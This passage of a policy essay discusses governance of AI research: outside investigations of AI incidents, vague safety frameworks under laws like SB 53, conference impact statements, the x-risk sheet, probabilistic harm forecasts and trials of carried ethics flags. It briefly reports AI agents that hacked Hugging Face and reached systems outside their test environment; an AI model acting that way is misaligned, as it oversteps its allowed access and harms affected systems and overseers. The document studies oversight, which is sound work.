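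Outside investigators can correct such mistakes, but so far only with the company's permission. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than 1,000 transcripts and six days on its premises, but it set the scope and could redact anything that was not already public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their own report gives a starting date of 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warning signs in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. These would best show whether the company had foreseen the harm and ignored it.

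The investigators write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. When the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the law should make companies accept investigations of sufficiently severe incidents, and drew a comparison with the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

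### Should companies be allowed to stay vague?

Companies have a reasonable case for flexible wording. Models change faster than policies, so a detailed list of tests can be out of date within months. Anthropic says that designing tests that show how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. If its framework had promised a fixed set of security tests in 2025, the company could have run them all and still missed the situation that caused trouble. Detailed descriptions of security measures could also help an attacker.

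Companies also have a more self-interested reason to keep their disclosures vague. The law firm Davis Polk points out that SB 53 requires companies to follow the practices they describe, which creates "an additional source of compliance risk". The more precisely a company describes a practice, the easier it is for the attorney general to show that the company didn't follow it. Businesses that write about risk for investors have much the same incentive to be vague.

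Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices already found in other companies' frameworks. The highest actual score was 35%, so at least some of the vagueness in the frameworks is a choice. The state laws also let companies redact material that would endanger security. Companies can change their frameworks at any time if they publish any important change with a justification within 30 days, so they can make a precise promise now and publicly revise it later.

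A company can make some precise promises without predicting what a model will do. For example, it could promise that if an agent reaches a system it wasn't supposed to reach during a test, it will halt the test until a senior person has reviewed the case. A company could have written that rule without imagining a message board, and the rule would have applied on 27 June. But under the present laws, a company that published the rule and broke it could face a penalty, while one that promised only to respond appropriately would be much harder to fault.

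## Which design features would make a requirement useful for AI safety?

Many weaknesses in impact statements have obvious remedies, but every remedy takes somebody's time, and people can game nearly all of them. Organisers can ask for statements earlier if authors write them too late, and can ask for a date and a number if the statements are vague.

### Asking before the choices are made

Conferences have the least room to ask early, because they usually first hear of a project when it is finished. Barnett and colleagues suggest requiring the ethics statement a week before the full paper is due, when authors register their abstracts. That would stop authors from writing it in the last hour, but a week is too short to redo an experiment. Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics pre-submission, requiring authors to describe their data collection and experiments at an early stage before they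 could submit a full paper. According to Hantke and colleagues, some computer security researchers have similarly suggested registering studies in advance, as medical researchers do, and setting up "federated review boards" to check the plans.

Funders and laboratories can much more easily ask about harms early because they pay for the project from the start. A funder can hold back the grant, as Stanford does, and a laboratory can hold back computing time. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists questions for this stage, such as whether the research could benefit some people while harming others. It doesn't explain how to decide which answers should change the design, which is harder.

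Moderate evidence supports asking for impact statements early. Stanford's interviews and the history of environmental assessment both suggest that late questions rarely change a design, but neither compares early and late statements directly. The main drawback is that someone must read plans for projects that never become papers. A team could also evade the rule by writing a plan vague enough to fit whatever it does later. Asking for a short update at submission would make this harder, since a reader could compare the update with the plan.

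### Sorting papers by risk

US environmental agencies exempt most of their actions from detailed study. A conference could screen papers in a similar way, with three tiers:

| Tier | Example | What the authors write | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | A proof about a training method, with no code or model released | One line naming the exemption | Organisers, for a random sample |
| Short | A way to compress existing models | Half a page on the main harm, who would suffer and what would help | The usual reviewers |
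| Full | An agent that writes and runs its own software | A full statement with forecasts | Two independent readers |

Authors shouldn't choose their own tier. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) presents a test for AI agents that create their own tools, which has many potential impacts to discuss, but its impact statement consists of ICML's instructions to authors, including the ready-made sentence that nothing needs highlighting.

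Organisers could instead set triggers that others can check, such as how much computing power a project used, whether the team releases a model, and whether its agents can act on the internet. The triggers should depend on what a system can do, because triggers based on intended use would miss general-purpose systems, as the present guidance largely does. Software such as ExploreGen might help with the initial sorting of papers, but according to *RiskLens* it supports developers and compliance staff, so a conference would have to test it on papers first.

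The top tier would have to be small. If it held 2% of the 9,400 papers that NeurIPS received in 2020, it would contain 188 papers, more than Stanford's panel had reviewed in about four years. The lower tiers would also need checking, because authors might leave out a detail that would trigger a full assessment. Organisers could read 100 exempt papers chosen at random. If 3% of exempt papers belonged in a higher tier, the organisers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

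Screening has a long history in environmental law, but that history doesn't show that it works for research papers. Screening can also be misused, as when Australian ministers used their power over it to exempt nearly all their own projects.

### The x-risk sheet

The most detailed set of questions written for AI safety comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Their "x-risk sheet" has 15 questions, seven for written answers and eight with a box to tick:

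| Part | Written answers | Boxes to tick if true |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term impact | How the work should reduce existential risk; which hazards it affects directly; which it affects indirectly; a future scenario in which it could save many lives | The results are fragile; no system could ever do the task much better than people; the method relies on human experts or reliability; it conflicts with capability or profit |
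| Balance between safety and capabilities | How it improves safety more than general capabilities; how it could speed up capabilities or existential risk | It advances an ordinary capabilities task; it helps with general goals such as planning; the skill goes with intelligence or education in people; the safety gain comes through greater capability |
| Other | Clarifications and uncertainties | None |

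The question about speeding up risk is the most useful for anticipating harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it as a devil's advocate question, meant to make authors identify drawbacks themselves. The question presupposes that every paper has some drawback, so an author who names none has visibly failed to answer it.

Researchers have used the sheet, though many of them belong to Hendrycks's own circle. He is an author of four papers that include one: *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), *Representation Engineering* (2023), *HarmBench* (2024) and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Two papers from outside that circle also include the sheet. One is *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which is about training AI on feedback from people with different kinds of expertise. Prize money may have encouraged some of this interest. In 2022, organisers of a NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000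 in prizes for good analyses of existential risk, according to their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*.

Several of the answers are much franker than a typical impact statement. *The Expertise Problem* admits that better training from feedback could hasten existential risk and let more people train advanced systems for antisocial purposes. It says the benefits will probably be larger, but that this is uncertain. *HarmBench*, which tests how well models refuse harmful requests, warns that tools for finding flaws could make AI more reliable and so encourage companies to give it more autonomy. The forecasting paper suggests that safety researchers should stop working on AI forecasting if they can't improve it without also making AI more capable in general.

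Other answers show how easy the sheet is to game. Asked about indirect effects, *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), the other paper from outside the circle, warns that solutions to existential risk will probably be less effective if people ignore its ideas, which almost any author could write. The sheet invites such answers because Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote it for safety research and assumed in the first question that the work reduces risk. If every conference paper had to include the sheet, many authors with nothing to say about safety would have to invent a connection.

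A funder of safety research could reasonably require the whole sheet, since its applicants already claim to reduce risk and the sheet gives critics a specific argument to challenge. A conference would do better to require only the devil's advocate question, for capabilities papers in its top tier. It would also need to add questions, because the sheet has none about how likely a harm is, when it might happen or what the researchers will do about it.

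Specific prompts have better experimental support than most of the other features, because in controlled tests Farsight and vivid stories both led people to name more harms. But those tests mostly involved people building products, and the uses of a research paper are more open-ended. Deng and colleagues point out that most tools of this kind are for people building products, and the UK's National Health Service likewise piloted an impact assessment for developers of medical AI. Answering a full set of questions properly takes over an hour, but a language model can produce answers in a few seconds. A conference could discourage authors from relying on a language model by having a reader ask them one follow-up question about their own answer.

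### Turning a vague warning into a forecast

Suppose the authors of a method for copying voices write, "Bad actors could misuse this technology." They could turn this into a forecast in four steps:

1. Name the event. Somebody uses the method to get past the voice check at a telephone bank.
2. Make it observable. Thieves rarely reveal which software they used, so the authors choose a published test by security researchers instead of a theft.
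3. Add a date, such as 31 December 2028.
4. Add a probability.

The result might be a statement such as "We estimate a 70% probability that, by 31 December 2028, independent researchers will report that speech made with our released code passed a bank's voice check." A bank that reads this knows what to test, and anyone can later check whether the prediction was right.

The Brier rule, which weather forecasters have used for decades, scores such a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

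| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Under this rule, authors can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *p* and an author reports *f*, the author's average score will be *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. An author who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.46 by reporting 20%. But an author may care more about getting the paper accepted than about a score in 2028, so the conference should hide the probabilities from technical reviewers until they have made their decision.

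A single score means little, because events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. With several hundred forecasts, a conference could check whether about a fifth of the events that authors rated at 20% had occurred. Authors could still get good scores by choosing easy questions. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance that an image compression method will start a war by 2028 will almost certainly get a nearly perfect score of 0.0001. To prevent this, an independent reader could choose the event, and both the reader and the authors could forecast it.

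The evidence for forecasts is mostly indirect. Auditors of environmental statements could check precise predictions but often not vague ones, yet the precise risk scores for birds at Spanish wind farms were useless. Forecasts make mistakes visible, but forecasters still have to learn from them. Forecasting also takes time, because someone must write each question carefully and someone else must determine the outcome years later.

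### Disasters are too rare to score

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* argues in its own x-risk sheet that forecasts work worst for the harms that most worry safety researchers. It says forecasting is useful for events with a probability of roughly 5% to 95%, but the greater need is to notice dangers that people have ignored. It also warns that leaders may treat a 3% chance as no chance, or put off cheap precautions while they wait for a better forecast.

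The Brier rule has the same weakness. If a disaster that could kill millions of people has a 1% chance of happening, the difference between forecasting 0% and forecasting 1% matters a great deal, but the expected score for the 0% forecast is only 0.0001 worse.

Laboratories can partly get around this by forecasting smaller events that might precede a disaster. Before each round of security tests, staff could write down the probability that an agent will reach a system outside the test environment. They would know within weeks whether one had. If they kept saying 2% and agents got out in a third of the rounds, managers would learn that the staff judged the risk poorly before anything worse happened. But staff can't estimate the probability of a danger nobody has thought of, so a laboratory also needs open-ended questions and outside readers.

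### Who reads the answers, and what follows

Prunkl and colleagues offered conferences a set of tentative recommendations in 2021, grouped under four headings:

- Transparency: organisers should explain what the statements are for and how reviewers will assess them.
- Guidance: they should provide example statements, training, and a pool of ethics experts whom authors can consult.
- Incentives: they should involve outside experts in reviewing, award prizes for good statements and encourage authors to cite them.
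- Deliberation: they should publish data on how well the rule works, discuss openly whether to keep it, and look for ways to reduce the legal and reputational cost of being frank.

They also warned that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate, while too little guidance could produce poor statements. They based their recommendations on comparisons with other kinds of research governance, not on trials. The warning about boilerplate has since proved correct at ICML, which provides a ready-made sentence.

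The evidence for using outside readers is fairly good, at least for finding harms. Stanford's panel raised issues that most applicants had left out, although the NeurIPS committees rarely agreed on which papers to flag. Nishi and colleagues recommend matching readers more closely to a paper's subject, because authors dismiss criticism that seems to come from a misunderstanding. One author they interviewed discounted a reviewer who had objected to text the team had already removed. But readers from the same field may share the authors' blind spots, so Stanford's practice of pairing a specialist with an outsider seems better. If two readers each spent three hours on every paper, a conference with 188 papers to review would need about 28 person-weeks of full-time work every year.

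At a laboratory, the reader also needs the authority to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises the AI company xAI's framework for being specific about its risk tests. But it gives the framework 0% on two other criteria, because the document mentions neither an executive in charge of risk nor a committee to advise management. The company may have such people, but the framework doesn't specify who must respond to a bad result. A company can also game this feature by choosing friendly readers or limiting what they see.

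Attaching consequences to impact statements can easily discourage honesty. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (2024), a paper from the Computing Community Consortium, observes that incentives and institutions often give researchers reasons to avoid anticipating harm. It argues that people are responsible for impacts they should have foreseen, whether or not they did. A conference could apply this principle by penalising omissions instead of disclosures. If authors disclose a serious harm, reviewers could ask about mitigation without lowering the paper's score. If an independent reader finds an obvious harm that the authors left out, the conference could make acceptance conditional on a revision.

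Such a rule would encourage authors to list every harm they can think of, as many companies do in their reports to investors. A limit of three harms would force authors to choose. Stricter penalties might not help much. USENIX Security got ethics sections into its papers by rejecting those without them, but several researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues warned that too much regulation would lead people to have language models write the sections.

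Funders and laboratories can tie consequences to actions, which are harder to fake than text. A funder could withhold the last tenth of a grant until the team has carried out its mitigation. A laboratory could decide in advance which test result will stop a project. Experience with environmental assessment supports this approach, since agencies took assessments most seriously where somebody could block a project.

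### Follow-up and flags that travel

A conference could follow up with little work by checking a sample of statements. Each year it could choose 100 statements from three years earlier and ask their authors and one independent reader what had happened since. Authors couldn't prepare because nobody would know in advance which papers the conference would choose. Some authors would have changed jobs or would report only good news, so the reader should look for evidence separately. A funder could make the same check part of its annual reports. The evidence for follow-up comes mainly from the environmental audits.

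Conferences also lose track of ethical concerns when authors submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to make those authors confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag. The authors would name the category of concern, such as privacy, and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the concern, and could reach a different verdict. The ordinary reviewers and area chair would not see the earlier review, the scores or the name of the first conference.

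There is good evidence for keeping the disclosure confidential. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers each judged one of 19 papers. Reviewers who learned that a similar conference had rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who did not (plausible range 0.24 to 1.30). Most participants were students, so experienced reviewers might be less easily influenced, but about a third of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were also fairly junior.

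Conferences have already asked about earlier rejections for other reasons. Stelmakh and colleagues report that in 2020 NeurIPS required authors to declare what they had changed in previously rejected papers, and IJCAI, a large AI conference, required them to attach the old reviews. A voluntary scheme at a functional programming conference did less well. It let authors upload earlier reviews, and the conference dropped the option after a year in which nobody used it.

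Authors could deny that anyone had flagged their paper. Organisers can check this for papers from ICLR, which publishes its reviews, but ordinary reviewers can look up the flag there too. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so those conferences would have to share their records. They would also need a way to cancel mistaken flags, since ethics reviewers have found many baseless. A flag could expire once an independent reader has cleared it.

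### When detail could help an attacker

A precise description of a harm might help somebody cause it, but the danger depends on the kind of detail. Criminals have probably already guessed that copied voices could fool a bank, so the forecast above reveals little. A list of the banks whose checks failed, with the settings that worked, would help them much more.

Computer security researchers handle this problem with coordinated disclosure. They privately tell a product's maker about a flaw, allow time for a repair and then publish. Hantke and colleagues mention a proposal to turn the practice into a common list of questions that researchers could ask themselves and ethics boards could adopt. An impact statement could similarly have a public part that gives the harm, its probability and the people at risk, and a private part that gives the technical steps. Researchers would send the private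 part to the banks and to one independent reader.

Withholding details temporarily works when somebody can fix the problem, as when a bank replaces its voice check. If a paper explains how to make a poison, no similar fix can protect the human body, so researchers should withhold the steps permanently. The conference should also keep as few copies as possible, because thieves could target its records.

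A team that wants to avoid embarrassment could also use secrecy as an excuse to be vague, by claiming that any detail would be dangerous. The independent reader should therefore see the full version and confirm publicly that there was a good reason for leaving anything out.

### A trial of carried flags

Conferences could test Nishi and colleagues' proposal before adopting it permanently. A trial might run as follows:

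1. ICLR lists the flagged papers that it has rejected or that authors have withdrawn.
2. A computer randomly puts half of them in a disclosure group and leaves the rest under the present rules. Papers that share an author go into the same group, so that nobody is subject to both sets of rules.
3. Authors in the disclosure group learn that other participating conferences will ask about the flag and have an independent reader check the answer.
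4. A year later, people who don't know which group a paper was in compare its two versions and record whether the methods or procedures changed.

The present rate of change is 17%. Suppose disclosure would raise it to 25%. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. With *p*₁ = 0.17, *p*₂ = 0.25 and their average *p* = 0.21, the standard formula for the number of papers in each group is:

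*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This gives about 405 papers in each group, or 810 in total. Keeping papers by the same author together would raise the number somewhat.

ICLR alone can't supply that many quickly. Nishi and colleagues could trace later versions of only about 18% of all flagged papers. If the same share held for the 1,100 flagged papers from 2026, they would yield about 200 resubmissions, so the trial would need roughly four years or several conferences. With only 200 papers, it could reliably detect an increase only if the rate at least doubled, to about 34%.

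Relying on traceable papers would also leave out any projects that authors abandoned because of the disclosure rule. Organisers could avoid this by requiring authors in both groups to report what became of their project. About three quarters of flagged papers are rejected or withdrawn, which would be roughly 820 of the 1,100 from 2026. With those reports, one year's papers would be almost enough, although the starting rate among all 820 might not be 17%. Organisers would also have to persuade authors to respond after the conference had rejected their papers.
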